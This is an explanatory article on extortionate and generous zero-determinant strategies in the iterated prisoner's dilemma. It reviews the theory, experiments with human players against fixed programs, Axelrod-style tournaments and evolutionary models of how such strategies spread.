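Bob's best reply to extortion is to cooperate fully, but if he is going to cooperate whatever happens, Alice can earn 5 a round by always defecting, compared with 3.73 from extorting him. Extortion and full cooperation are therefore not a Nash equilibrium, as *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (Roemheld, 2013) explains. Two extortioners are not in equilibrium either, because each could earn more than 1 by giving in to the other. Two generous players, by contrast, get 3 each, and neither can gain by changing strategy.

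This makes the premise that Alice will not change even more important. If she might adapt, Bob's unconditional cooperation could lead her to always defect, leaving him with 0. Roemheld answers that a true extortioner would not be tempted, because she understands that Bob is responding to her strategy and would stop cooperating if she stopped rewarding it. She therefore passes up 5 now to keep getting 3.73. Alice has good reason to do this if Bob is still adapting, but not if he has committed to cooperating forever.

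The same unequal split can be part of an equilibrium if both players use threats. Suppose they follow an eleven-round cycle in which both cooperate for seven rounds, then Alice defects for four while Bob keeps cooperating. She averages 41/11 per round and he averages 21/11 (about 1.91), exactly as under extortion. Each also plans to defect forever if the other departs from the cycle. If the probability of another round is above about 0.86, neither can gain by departing, so Bob does best by going along, and his own threat deters Alice from taking more.

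Two equalisers can also be in equilibrium with an unequal split. For example, Alice can fix Bob's score at 1.91 while Bob fixes hers at 3. Neither player can score 3.73 this way, because an equaliser can give the other player at most R.

Some economists therefore saw little new in extortion. As Hilbe and colleagues describe this view in *Partners or rivals*, Press and Dyson had merely found simple strategies that do what the folk theorem's threats could already do. Hilbe and colleagues reply that the folk theorem assumes players who want to maximise their payoffs, while a ZD strategy enforces its relation whatever the other player wants. Roemheld adds that the folk theorem shows an unequal division can be stable but not how two players would reach it. A permanent threat gives Bob an all-or-nothing choice, whereas an extortioner rewards partial cooperation with partial gains, so an adapting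 player can reach the split by trial and error.

### How long is long enough?

The scores of 3.73 and 1.91 are averages over an endless game. In a short game, Bob may do better by taking 5 when he can. Suppose Alice starts by defecting and then uses the strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), which has an extortion factor of three. Bob does better by always cooperating than by always defecting if the expected length of the game is more than 3.6 rounds. But always cooperating is his best reply only if the expected length is more than about 9.3 rounds. In a shorter game, he can do better by defecting after rounds of mutual cooperation.

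The higher the extortion factor, the longer the game must be for full cooperation to be the best reply. With a factor of ten and the free parameter φ again at half its maximum, the expected length must be more than about 25 rounds. Roemheld notes more generally that impatience limits how large the extortion factor can be.

Alice can allow for a limited future when she designs her strategy. In *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2021) studied strategies that fix the relation between the players' scores when later rounds count for less. They proved that an adapting player still ends up cooperating fully if T + S is above 2P. With the usual payoffs, such strategies exist only if each round counts for more than half as much as the one before, and the range of strategies narrows as the weight falls toward one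 half. A short future is therefore a better reason to resist an extortioner who has not planned for it than one who has.

### Other partners, and the reception in 2012

Suppose Bob deals equally often with several honest partners, earning 3 a round from each, and they can see how he treats Alice. He gains 0.91 a round by giving in to her instead of refusing. But if this leads even one honest partner to start extorting him on the same terms, he loses 1.09 a round from that partner, which is more than he gained. A reputation for refusing could therefore be worth the points he gives up with Alice. Chen and Fu examine this possibility for "unbending" strategies, which are fixed strategies against which an extortioner earns most by asking for an even split. The reputation helps only if potential extortioners can see it and adjust their demands.

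Early publicity for Press and Dyson's result often ignored the difference between one opponent and many. In June 2012 the website Edge published Press and Dyson's discussion *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent"*, with a commentary by the writer William Poundstone. Axelrod's tournaments had seemed to teach players not to be too clever or unfair, but Poundstone wrote that Press and Dyson had shown that "cleverness and unfairness triumph after all". Roemheld called this kind of reception hyperbolic.

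Shulman wrote his post out of annoyance with the hype, though he found the paper itself "simply astounding". He objected that tit-for-tat's reputation rests on its total score against many different players. It never outscores the player it is facing, but it earns a lot in its many cooperative games. Extortion works best against a single opponent, preferably one who adapts. An extortioner can exploit players that tit-for-tat cannot, but so can a player who always defects. His objection seems fair, since Press and Dyson had shown how to get the larger share from one opponent, not which strategy does best against many.

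Stewart and Plotkin (2012) tested this with a tournament of about twenty strategies in *Extortion and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the commentary published alongside the paper. By Shulman's account, an extortioner with a factor of two came second in matches won but second to last in total points. The player who always defected came first in matches won and last in points. A generous ZD strategy, which Press and Dyson had not considered, earned the most points. Dyson wrote on Edge that the commentary had made everything much clearer to him, and that he remained very sceptical of the game as a model for the evolution of cooperation.

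In the same discussion, Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected to the word "evolutionary" in the paper's title. They wrote that evolution requires a population, and that Press and Dyson's opponents "don't evolve but adapt". In a population, a successful strategy spreads and its users increasingly meet each other. Extortioners who meet each other earn no more than P.

### Does Bob care only about his own score?

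Bob may also object to being treated unfairly, or he may be competing with Alice. Roemheld gives the example of firms fighting for dominance of a market, where earning less than a rival can be worse than both earning little. If Bob has either concern, refusing lowers his own payoff by much less than it lowers Alice's. At a factor of three, he loses 0.91 a round and Alice loses 2.73. At a factor of ten, he loses only 0.31 and she loses 3.13.

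Bob can do even more damage if T + S is less than 2P. Roemheld noticed this in 2013, ten years before Chen and Fu's paper, and gave an example with T = 11, R = 10, P = 9 and S = 0. Against an extortion factor of ten, Bob can toss a coin every round and average 8.75, while Alice averages 6.46. Compared with mutual defection, he loses a quarter of a point and she loses about two and a half.

A player may have reason to accept unfair terms even while disliking them. Milinski, in *Extortion*, calls extortion "prosocial" because the strategy mostly cooperates and leads the other player to cooperate, so both end up better off than under mutual defection. But that comparison makes extortion look better than it is, since an even split would give the pair a total of 6 points a round, compared with 5.64 under an extortion factor of three.

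A program that maximises only its own score meets this premise by design. People often do not. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) found in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* that people punished extortionate programs by refusing to cooperate fully. But in the experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer.

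## How people respond to extortionate and generous programs

In 2013, Hilbe and colleagues put 60 first-year biology students at the universities of Kiel and Hamburg in Bob's position, each against a computer program with a fixed ZD strategy. The students sat behind partitions, used pseudonyms and played 60 rounds. The experimenters did not tell them how long the game would last or whether the opponent was a person or a computer. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, the students learned only that they were "matched with an opponent with whom they will interact for many rounds".

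The payoffs were €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and nothing, the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 in units of ten cents. Two of the four programs were extortionate and two were generous, with a strong version (factor χ = 3) and a mild version (χ = 1.5) of each. All four used the largest possible φ. The extortionate programs defected in the first round and the generous ones cooperated.

| Program | Students | Strategy | Program's payoff per round | Student's payoff per round |
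|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | (0.692, 0, 0.538, 0) | €0.192 | €0.128 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | (0.857, 0, 0.786, 0) | €0.208 | €0.165 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | (1, 0.077, 1, 0.154) | €0.235 | €0.260 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | (1, 0.182, 1, 0.364) | €0.237 | €0.280 |

On average, the extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, and the generous programs earned less, as the theory predicts. Under strong extortion, the program's gain over mutual defection was 3.3 times the student's. One would expect a ratio slightly above three in a short game that the program opens with a defection.

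The generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. If the students had always cooperated, strong extortion would have earned about €0.37 a round and mild extortion €0.33, compared with €0.30 for generosity. Instead, the students cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds against extortion and 67.7% against generosity. With the generous programs, cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With the extortionate programs, it rose from 30.3% to 39.7%, which could be due to chance. By the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion had stopped cooperating altogether, and fewer than 14% cooperated every time, compared with more than 63% of those facing generosity.

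### What refusing costs

Under strong extortion, a student who cooperated ten percentage points less often earned €0.011 less per round, and the program earned €0.029 less. Hilbe and colleagues call withholding cooperation in this way a form of costly punishment. The program lost about 2.6 times as much as the student, which is close to the ratio researchers typically use in experiments where people can pay to fine each other.

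The ratio follows from the program's extortion factor of three, so we can't infer from it whether the students meant to punish anyone. A student who defected out of confusion would have reduced the program's payoff as much as one who defected out of spite.

The students had slightly more to gain from cooperating with the extortionate programs than with the generous ones. In the long run, always cooperating with the strong extortioner earns €0.091 a round more than always defecting, compared with €0.077 for the strongly generous program. For the mild programs, the difference is €0.154 with the extortioner and €0.143 with the generous program.

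Hilbe and colleagues doubt that slow learning explains the result, because the programs were equally complex and rewarded cooperation about equally, yet only the generous ones led students to cooperate more. They think many students wanted a fair outcome. The most profitable choice against a generous program also leads to equal scores, whereas against an extortioner it leads to the most unequal scores. More than half of the students said in a questionnaire that equality had affected their decisions.

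### Fairness or habit?

Students tended to repeat the program's last move, and this habit alone could explain most of the difference in cooperation. Across all games, they cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. If every student had followed exactly this rule, without learning or caring about fairness, they would have cooperated in the long run in about 37% of rounds against the two extortionate programs and about 63% against the two generous ones. That is about three quarters of the actual gap. The extortionate programs never cooperate after a defection, so a conditional cooperator spends much of the game stuck in mutual defection with them. The generous programs sometimes do cooperate after a defection, which can lead the student to cooperate again.

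This calculation only checks consistency, because the two percentages come from the same games. A separate experiment provides an independent comparison. Two players who both followed the rule would cooperate in 54% of rounds and earn €0.232 each. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had 15 pairs of Kiel biology students play each other for 49 rounds with the same payoffs. On average, the students cooperated in 54.8% of rounds and earned €0.231.

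Hilbe and colleagues acknowledge that the habit may itself come from a wish for fairness. But a conditional cooperator can resist extortion without recognising it. The drawback is that when two people with this habit play each other, they miss out on nearly half the cooperation they could have had.

The students' cooperation with the extortionate programs was roughly stable throughout the game, and if anything slightly higher at the end than at the start. This does not fit Milinski's description of them as giving in to extortion during the first half and punishing it later, which might have meant that they gradually noticed the unfair split.

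The gap in cooperation between extortionate and generous programs also appeared in a larger sample. For *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation* (2020), de Melo and Terada recruited 321 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each played 20 rounds against one of the two strong programs, believing their partner was another participant. The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 2, each two more than usual, so the same probabilities still gave a factor of three. People cooperated about 31 percentage points less with the extortionate program than with the generous one.

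After each round, participants also reported how they felt and how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate in the next. In a statistical analysis, lower expectations of cooperation accounted for about 21 points of the gap and less joy for about 12, and the program's strategy had no significant effect beyond these. This fits conditional cooperation well but does not prove that expectations caused the decisions, because the experimenters measured expectations without varying them independently.

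The partner had an animated face, which either smiled after mutual cooperation and looked regretful after exploiting the participant, or did the reverse. The friendlier pattern raised cooperation with the generous program but made no difference with the extortionate one. Angelika-Nikita, de Melo and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion* and found that people's feelings depended mainly on the partner's expressions, while their decisions depended strongly on the partner's moves. This suggests that people didn't refuse to cooperate mainly because they felt wronged, since their feelings and decisions should then have been more closely linked.

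### Telling people that they face a computer

Wang and colleagues suspected that the students in the 2013 experiment had too little time to learn, and that many of them thought they were playing a person. They tested both possibilities in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. At Zhejiang University, 256 students in eight groups of 32 played one of the two strong programs for a minimum of either 60 or 500 rounds. After the minimum, each round had a one-in-ten chance of being the last. The experimenters told half of the groups that their opponent would be a fixed computer program, and the other half only that it would be fixed.

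| What participants heard | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Fixed opponent" | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more |
| "Fixed computer program" | No significant difference | Extortion earned more |

In the long, informed games, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous program 2.26. Half of the extortionate programs averaged more than the 3 points a round that mutual cooperation yields. Over the last 60 rounds their average was 3.13. People's cooperation with them rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100.

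Participants also scored higher when they gave in. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on these two groups alone, gives an average of 1.70 points for people facing extortion, compared with 1.28 for the German students against the same program. The program's average was higher too, by 1.02 points.

Neither more rounds nor knowing that the opponent was a computer was enough alone to overcome people's reluctance to cooperate with the extortionate program. Participants who had heard only of a "fixed opponent" cooperated with it less and less over 500 rounds, so the German students' reluctance probably wasn't due only to playing too few rounds. In the 60-round games, people who knew that they faced a computer still cooperated less with the extortionate program than with the generous one. Conditional cooperation and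 slow learning can explain that gap, but concern for fairness towards another person cannot.

Learning is slow because defecting always yields a higher payoff in the current round. Xu and colleagues calculate that, after mutual cooperation, a person facing the extortioner can expect 3.77 from defecting and 2.08 from cooperating. After the person's own defection, the figures are 1 and 0. The reward for cooperating comes one round later, when someone who has just cooperated can expect at least 1.61 from the next move, compared with at most 1 for someone who has just defected.

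The generous program makes this easier to notice because it always answers cooperation with cooperation, while the strong extortioner does so only 54% to 69% of the time. Equally complex programs may therefore not be equally easy to learn from, which weakens Hilbe and colleagues' case against slow learning.

People make mistakes even when they have nothing to learn about the opponent. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2024) told participants that they were playing a computer that would cooperate until the participant defected, then defect forever. Only 1–2% of participants always made the choices that rational choice theory predicts, and only 3–5% did so at least 95% of the time.

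People who know that their opponent is a computer may stop caring whether the split is fair, or they may stop hoping that a protest will win them better terms. All the participants had heard that the opponent's strategy was fixed, but that is easier to believe of a program than of a person. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would respond the same way to a person with a fixed strategy.

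Informed participants retaliated much less in the long games. They cooperated 78% of the time after the extortioner had cooperated and 61% after it had defected, a difference of 17 points, compared with 59 points over all four programs in the 2013 experiment. However, people can still reciprocate with machines. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, people cooperated more with a pre-programmed partner that played tit-for-tat than with one that moved at random, after controlling for whether the experimenters had called it a bot or a person.

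The evidence that extortion can beat generosity against people is still limited. It comes from one laboratory, where 32 people faced one extortionate program under the right conditions. Xu and colleagues ran those sessions in November 2014, and if the other six groups played later, some of the difference could come from who took part. The replication by de Melo and Terada does not add to this evidence, because their participants believed they were playing other people.

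### Why generosity earned so little

The extortionate program earned more than the generous one in the long, informed games, partly because the generous program did badly. The generous program would have earned 3 points a round with full cooperation, but it earned only 2.26. People cooperated with it in 64.5% of rounds, about as often as with the extortionate program (68.4%).

One reason is that people lose little by defecting against a generous program. The participants fell short of 3 by only 0.25 points a round, while the program fell short by 0.74. Even a person who always defects against it averages 2.23. These participants also varied much more in how often they cooperated than those who faced extortion did.

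People may also have felt free to take advantage of a machine. They cooperated 66% of the time after the generous program had cooperated, compared with 78% after the extortionate program had. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) cites several recent studies in which people cooperated less when they knew they were facing an AI.

In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged messages with a new partner in each of ten rounds and knew whether that partner was a person or a machine. They cooperated as often with agents designed to act fairly as with other people. They cooperated less often with agents that almost always cooperated, and also with selfish agents.

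Indifference towards a machine could therefore help explain both results in the long games. People who do not care what the machine earns have less reason to punish an extortionate program or to repay a generous one.

### Whether refusal disciplines a human extortioner

Unlike a fixed program, a person can respond to a refusal. The 15 pairs in Becks and Milinski's experiment were a control group. In another 18 pairs, the experimenters picked one player at random and offered that player an extra €10 for earning at least 10% more than the partner. Both players knew who had been picked. In a further 18 pairs, either player could win the bonus this way.

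The bonus reduced the cooperation rate from 54.8% in the control group to 35% in both other groups. Average earnings before the bonus fell from €0.231 to about €0.19 a round, and mutual defection rose from 24% of rounds to about 45%. Ten of the 18 players picked at random finished far enough ahead to collect the €10 bonus.

Becks and Milinski identified 19 players in the bonus groups whose play looked like extortion. Their partners often defected, although the partners would have earned more by cooperating fully. Even so, the extortioners were no more likely to answer cooperation with cooperation in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30, and they generally became less likely to do so in groups where only one player could win the bonus. They earned less in the game itself than the generous players in the control group, but the bonus more than made up the difference.

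Their persistence makes sense given the size of the bonus. Over 49 rounds, the average player in the bonus groups earned about €2 less than the average control player, far less than the €10 bonus. A partner could have blocked the bonus by always defecting, since nobody can finish ahead of a player who always defects. But the partner would then have earned little more than €0.10 a round.

It is less clear that these players were using extortion in Press and Dyson's sense. Becks and Milinski selected them partly because they had finished at least 10% ahead, which guaranteed an unequal split, and they acknowledge that the behaviour was not strict extortion. Cooperation fell whether or not the behaviour counts as extortion. Rewarding a player for beating the other side, and not just for its own total, made bargaining worse for the pair. The same could happen if a firm judged its automated bargainer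 by how far it finished ahead of its counterparts.

Players were also less willing to play again with extortioners. They rated how much they would like to play with the same partner again, from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Generous players in the control group received an average rating of 2.0 from their partners, while extortioners whose partners could not win the bonus received 5.1.

Other advantages can also encourage extortion. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, found more extortion when one player could replace uncooperative partners. In a related game with unequal roles, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that extortion succeeded only when partners could see how often the player attempting it had cooperated before.

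### When people know that the bargainer is automated

The Zhejiang results suggest that telling people they are dealing with a machine can make them more vulnerable to extortion. If the dealings are long and people believe the program will not change, many eventually accept the smaller share.

These results may not carry over to a program that bargains for an owner. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, participants showed little concern for fairness or reciprocity when the machine's payoff went to nobody or to the machine itself. When a human received the money, many participants treated the machine much as they would a person. People who know that a company profits from a program's extortion might therefore refuse as often as the German students did. An experiment with long games and an owner who receives the program's earnings could test this.

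How a machine is described can also affect how people play. *Descriptions of artificial opponents shape human competitive behaviour* (2026) reports on 1,033 pairs who competed for a prize over 30 rounds. The experimenters varied what people heard about possible opponents separately from whom they actually faced. Mentioning a human opponent and mentioning an AI trained to play optimally moved prices in opposite directions. Mentioning the optimal AI was also associated with a rate of mutual success 4.6 percentage points lower, while the other descriptions showed no such association. Telling people they are dealing with a computer could therefore have different effects depending on what they think it is designed to do.

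Refusing also makes more sense against a program whose owner may adjust it. The participants at Zhejiang had no owner to put pressure on.

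## Extortion in tournaments and evolving populations

With the usual payoffs, an extortioner's average score is never below its opponent's, so extortion is a good way to win matches. But a player with many partners usually cares more about its total points, and ranking strategies by points can nearly reverse their ranking by wins.

Suppose tit-for-tat plays a 200-round match against an extortioner with a factor of two that plays (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0). If both open with cooperation, they keep cooperating until the extortioner defects by chance. Tit-for-tat then retaliates, and after about 13 rounds on average, both defect for the rest of the match. Tit-for-tat retaliates successfully for every exploitation except the last, so the extortioner wins by exactly five points. The average score is about 228 to 223, whereas two tit-for-tat players would have earned 600 each.

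### Tournaments from Axelrod to 2012

Axelrod ranked strategies by points. In his first tournament, each of 14 programs played the others, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, came first. It came first again in the second tournament, among 63 strategies.

Luck played some part in the results of Axelrod's second tournament. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code to run again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repeats, with an average of 2.88 points a turn. Otto Borufsen's entry won another 31%. It is a version of tit-for-tat that tries to break out of cycles of retaliation and checks every 25 turns whether the opponent seems random or hostile. The original runner-up usually finished low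 in the top fifteen.

The results also depended on which strategies entered. When Knight and colleagues added newer strategies, they found that Axelrod's field had been especially favourable to tit-for-tat, and that some little-known entries did well in more varied fields and when moves were subject to error. The code for the first tournament is lost. *Running Axelrod's First Tournament*, part of the documentation for Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of strategies, reconstructs the tournament from Axelrod's descriptions, and the result changes with the random seed.

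Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament, described earlier, was the first to include extortionate and generous ZD strategies. Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments* lists where most of the 19 entrants finished on each measure.

| Strategy | Rank by points | Rank by matches won |
|---|---|---|
| Generous ZD, factor of two | 1 | 16 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2 | 18 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 7 | 13 |
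| Toss a coin | 8 | 8 |
| Tit-for-tat with 10% extra defections | 16 | 4 |
| Extortioner, factor of two | 18 | 2 |

The top two places on points are weaker evidence for generosity than they may seem. A player that tossed a coin every round outscored more than half the field, so many of the other entrants must have done badly. Several of them were "probers", which open with a defection to test whether the opponent can be exploited. According to Axelrod-Python, the published commentary does not define all the entrants precisely, so anyone repeating the tournament has to guess at some of them.

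### A tournament with 204 strategies

A much larger tournament produced the same result for extortion but a less favourable one for generosity. In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament without errors among 204 strategies from the library.

| Rank by points | Strategy | Points per turn | Matches won | Rounds of mutual defection |
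|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trained, longer memory | 2.944 | 23% | 9% |
| 4 | Trained, memory-one | 2.908 | 21% | 13% |
| 31 | Generous ZD, factor of two | 2.721 | 0% | 8% |
| 69 | Tit-for-tat | 2.638 | 0% | 16% |
| 88 | Win-stay lose-shift | 2.616 | 10% | 12% |
| 200 | Extortioner, factor of two | 1.821 | 85% | 65% |
| 201 | Extortioner, factor of four | 1.820 | 87% | 70% |
| 203 | Always defect | 1.808 | 93% | 80% |

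The extortioner with a factor of two gained an average of 0.82 above mutual defection, so its opponents must have gained about half as much, 0.41. Both gains were small because the two sides spent nearly two thirds of their rounds in mutual defection. The extortioner with a factor of four took a larger share of a smaller total and ended up with practically the same score as the first. Both extortioners earned barely more than a player that always defected.

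Computer searches produced the leading strategies by adjusting them to score as many points as possible. Knight and colleagues found that these strategies did not extort each other but behaved extortionately towards many lower-ranked opponents. They showed this by comparing each strategy's record of play with the nearest extortionate strategy, a method explained in a later section.

Training seems to have mattered more than the leaders' longer memory. The trained memory-one strategy in fourth place scored only 0.036 points a turn less than the winner, and 0.27 more than tit-for-tat. Training also prepared the leaders for tournaments of this kind, an advantage that a bargainer entering an unfamiliar market would not have.

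These leaders are an imperfect model for a bargainer that is supposed to treat honest partners well. They show that a program can avoid being extorted and still cooperate most of the time. But they extorted the opponents that allowed it, and an honest partner that is too trusting could easily be one of them.

### What happens when successful strategies spread

In the discussion that Press and Dyson published on Edge, Dyson noticed that the 2012 results reversed sharply between points and wins, and concluded that the strategy "best for outcome is worst for evolution". He was measuring evolutionary success by matches won. In a large population, the strategy that is best for points is also best for evolution, because selection acts on a player's average payoff against everyone it meets.

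Models of evolution make this precise with a rule for how strategies spread. In one common version, a player compares its average payoff with that of another player chosen at random, and switches to the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−σ × difference)),

where the difference is the other player's payoff minus its own. The number σ is the strength of selection. At σ = 0 payoffs make no difference and players copy at random, while a large σ means they nearly always copy whoever is doing better. The model can stand for genes spreading by reproduction, or for firms imitating more profitable competitors.

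Three strategies illustrate how an invasion works: always defect, an extortioner with a factor of two, and the generous ZD strategy that won in 2012, (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4). Each cell of the table shows the row player's payoff.

| | Against always defect | Against extortioner | Against generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1.89 |
| Extortioner | 1 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Generous | 0.78 | 1.67 | 3 |

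Suppose that a large population consists of extortioners, and that a small share x of them switch to the generous strategy. Players meet at random, so the averages are

extortioner: 1 × (1 − x) + 7/3 × x = 1 + 4x/3

generous: 5/3 × (1 − x) + 3 × x = 5/3 + 4x/3.

The generous players score 2/3 of a point more than the extortioners on average, whatever x is. When generous players are rare, they get 1.67 from extortioners, who get only 1 from each other. When they are common, they get 3 from each other, while extortioners get only 2.33 from them. With σ = 1, an extortioner that compares itself with a generous player switches 66% of the time, and a generous player that compares itself with an extortioner switches 34% of the time. The generous players therefore take over, even though they lose every match against an extortioner.

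A single generous player could still disappear by bad luck before it spreads. In a population of 100 with σ = 1, it has about a 48% chance of eventually taking over, compared with 1% for a mutant whose payoffs are the same as everyone else's.

Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything*, put the general argument in terms of evolutionary stability. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if it earns more against itself than any rare mutant earns against it. If some mutant earns the same, the strategy must earn more against that mutant than the mutant earns against itself. Extortioners fail this test because they earn only P from each other, so any opponent that gets more than P from them can invade.

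Even players that always cooperate can invade a population of extortioners, since they get 2.25 from an extortioner with a factor of two. But they cannot eliminate extortion, because an extortioner gets 3.5 from them and they get only 3 from each other. The mixture settles at two extortioners for every five cooperators. Hilbe and colleagues found the same kind of coexistence in the donation game, although tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift or always defecting could disrupt it.

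Equalisers have a similar weakness. Adami and Hintze studied one that holds every opponent's average payoff at 2, so two equalisers earn 2 each. It averages 2.45 against win-stay lose-shift, so it wins every match. But players using win-stay lose-shift average 3 against each other, and they displaced the equaliser from every starting mixture tested, including one that was 90% equalisers. Simulations with 1,024 players and matches of about 500 moves gave much the same result as the equations.

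### Mutation, errors and recognition

Mutation can reverse the outcome of a contest between two strategies. Adami and Hintze tested the same equaliser against a forgiving strategy, (0.935, 0.229, 0.266, 0.42). With no mutation, the equaliser wins narrowly, because it earns 2.125 against the forgiving players, who earn 2.11 from each other. But when they started a population with the equaliser and gave each probability a 1% chance of mutating, the population evolved towards the forgiving strategy. Most mutants of a ZD strategy are not ZD themselves, and they tend to do badly.

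A low error rate affects which cooperative strategy replaces extortion more than it affects whether extortion is replaced. If each player makes the wrong move 1% of the time, two copies of Alice, the extortioner in the opening example, average 1.14 each. An occasional mistaken cooperation gets them out of mutual defection for a while, but this hardly improves their prospects. At the same error rate, two of the generous players average 2.93 and two win-stay lose-shift players average 2.95, while tit-for-tat falls to 2.25.

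Extortioners would be harder to displace if they could recognise each other and cooperate. In the example above, they would then get 3 from each other instead of 1, and would take over from the generous players if they started with more than a third of the population. Adami and Hintze calculated that if users of their equaliser can identify each other by a label and cooperate, they defeat players that always defect as long as they start with more than 20% of the population. If the defectors also learn to recognise and cooperate with their own kind, the threshold rises to 69%. Opponents can also imitate the label, so the advantage may not last.

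### When the population is small

Extortion can survive in a small population, where a player competes with the same few players it bargains with. Suppose one mutant joins M − 1 extortioners and gains g above P from each of them, so its average gain is g. Each extortioner gains χg from the mutant and nothing from the other extortioners, an average of χg/(M − 1). The extortioners therefore gain more on average than the mutant if M − 1 is less than χ.

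With an extortion factor of two, extortioners earn more than the mutant only in a population of two. They earn the same in a population of three and less in any larger one. With a factor of ten, they earn more in populations of up to ten. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, likewise found that only sufficiently demanding extortioners are stable in a small population. A lone extortioner, by contrast, is usually advised not to be too greedy.

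When Hilbe and colleagues let mutants adopt any memory-one strategy, selection favoured extortion only in very small populations, of up to about ten players with their payoffs. Larger populations earned more on average, as their players more often adopted strategies close to win-stay lose-shift.

The same logic applies wherever players gain from finishing ahead of each other. Becks and Milinski's students who competed for a bonus were in effect playing in a population of two.

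### How extortion can help cooperation spread

Although extortioners cannot stay dominant in a large population, they can help it move from mutual defection to cooperation. A few generous players among players that always defect earn less than the defectors do, because they get 0.78 against each defector while defectors get 1 against each other. Under the payoffs in the table above, generous players must make up more than a sixth of the population to earn more than the defectors.

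Extortioners face no such barrier. They earn 1 from defectors, just as the defectors do, so their numbers can drift upwards by chance. If they take over, a single generous player earns more than they do, and generosity can spread. Hilbe and colleagues found this in simulations in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. A population limited to always defecting and win-stay lose-shift spent most of its time defecting. Adding either extortioners or tit-for-tat let it escape defection. Win-stay lose-shift then became the most common strategy in large populations, while extortion was never the most common.

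Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen's model explains why extortion has this effect. It includes only strategies that enforce a linear relation between the two players' scores, and describes each strategy by two numbers, a baseline and a slope. The baseline is what the strategy earns against a copy of itself, and the slope is how much the opponent's score rises for each point the player gains. For an extortioner, the slope is 1/χ. If two players have the same slope s, raising one player's baseline by one point changes that player's score against the other by s/(1 + s) points.

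For an extortioner with a factor of two, s is 1/2, so each extra point in a mutant's baseline raises its score by a third of a point. The generous player in the worked example has a baseline two points higher, so it gets 1.67 from an extortioner instead of 1. Always defecting has a slope of −1/4, because an opponent that starts cooperating loses one point for every four that the defector gains. With a negative slope, a higher baseline lowers the mutant's score. A population of defectors therefore has to drift to a positive slope, which at a baseline of P means extortion, before selection can favour more cooperation.

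To test this, Hilbe and colleagues reran the simulation without strategies close to extortion. Average payoffs fell at every population size they tried, even though extortioners earn as little from each other as any strategy in the model. In the largest populations, cooperation almost never got started. The effect may be weaker where there are other routes to cooperation. The model leaves out most memory-one strategies, and in the earlier simulations tit-for-tat also provided such a route.

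### Why generous strategies are hard to replace

*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) showed that others do not exploit a generous player out of existence if it is only moderately generous, even though such a player loses more than its opponent whenever the two fail to cooperate.

Suppose that a rare mutant falls short of 3 by u when it plays a generous resident. The resident falls short by χu, but residents rarely meet the mutant and get 3 from each other. The mutant almost always meets residents, so it does worse on average than they do. If mutants cooperate fully with each other, they do better than residents only once they make up more than 1/(1 + χ) of the population. This threshold is lower when the residents are more generous.

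Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if selection never gives a mutant a better chance of taking over than pure luck would. When selection is weak, a generous ZD strategy in a population of N players is robust if its factor is no higher than

(2N − 1)/(N + 1).

The limit is 1.73 for ten players and 1.97 for a hundred, and approaches two as the population grows. The 2012 tournament winner, with a factor of exactly two, is therefore slightly too generous to be robust in any finite population. The result also holds against mutants with longer memories, because even they cannot average more than 3 with each other. Only generous ZD strategies are robust, and with more than two players, some generous strategy can replace any ZD strategy that does not cooperate fully with itself.

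Stewart and Plotkin also simulated populations of different sizes in which mutants could adopt any memory-one strategy. Except when very small, the populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous ZD strategies as expected by chance. But these strategies make up a tiny fraction of all memory-one strategies, so the populations did not necessarily spend most of their time near them.

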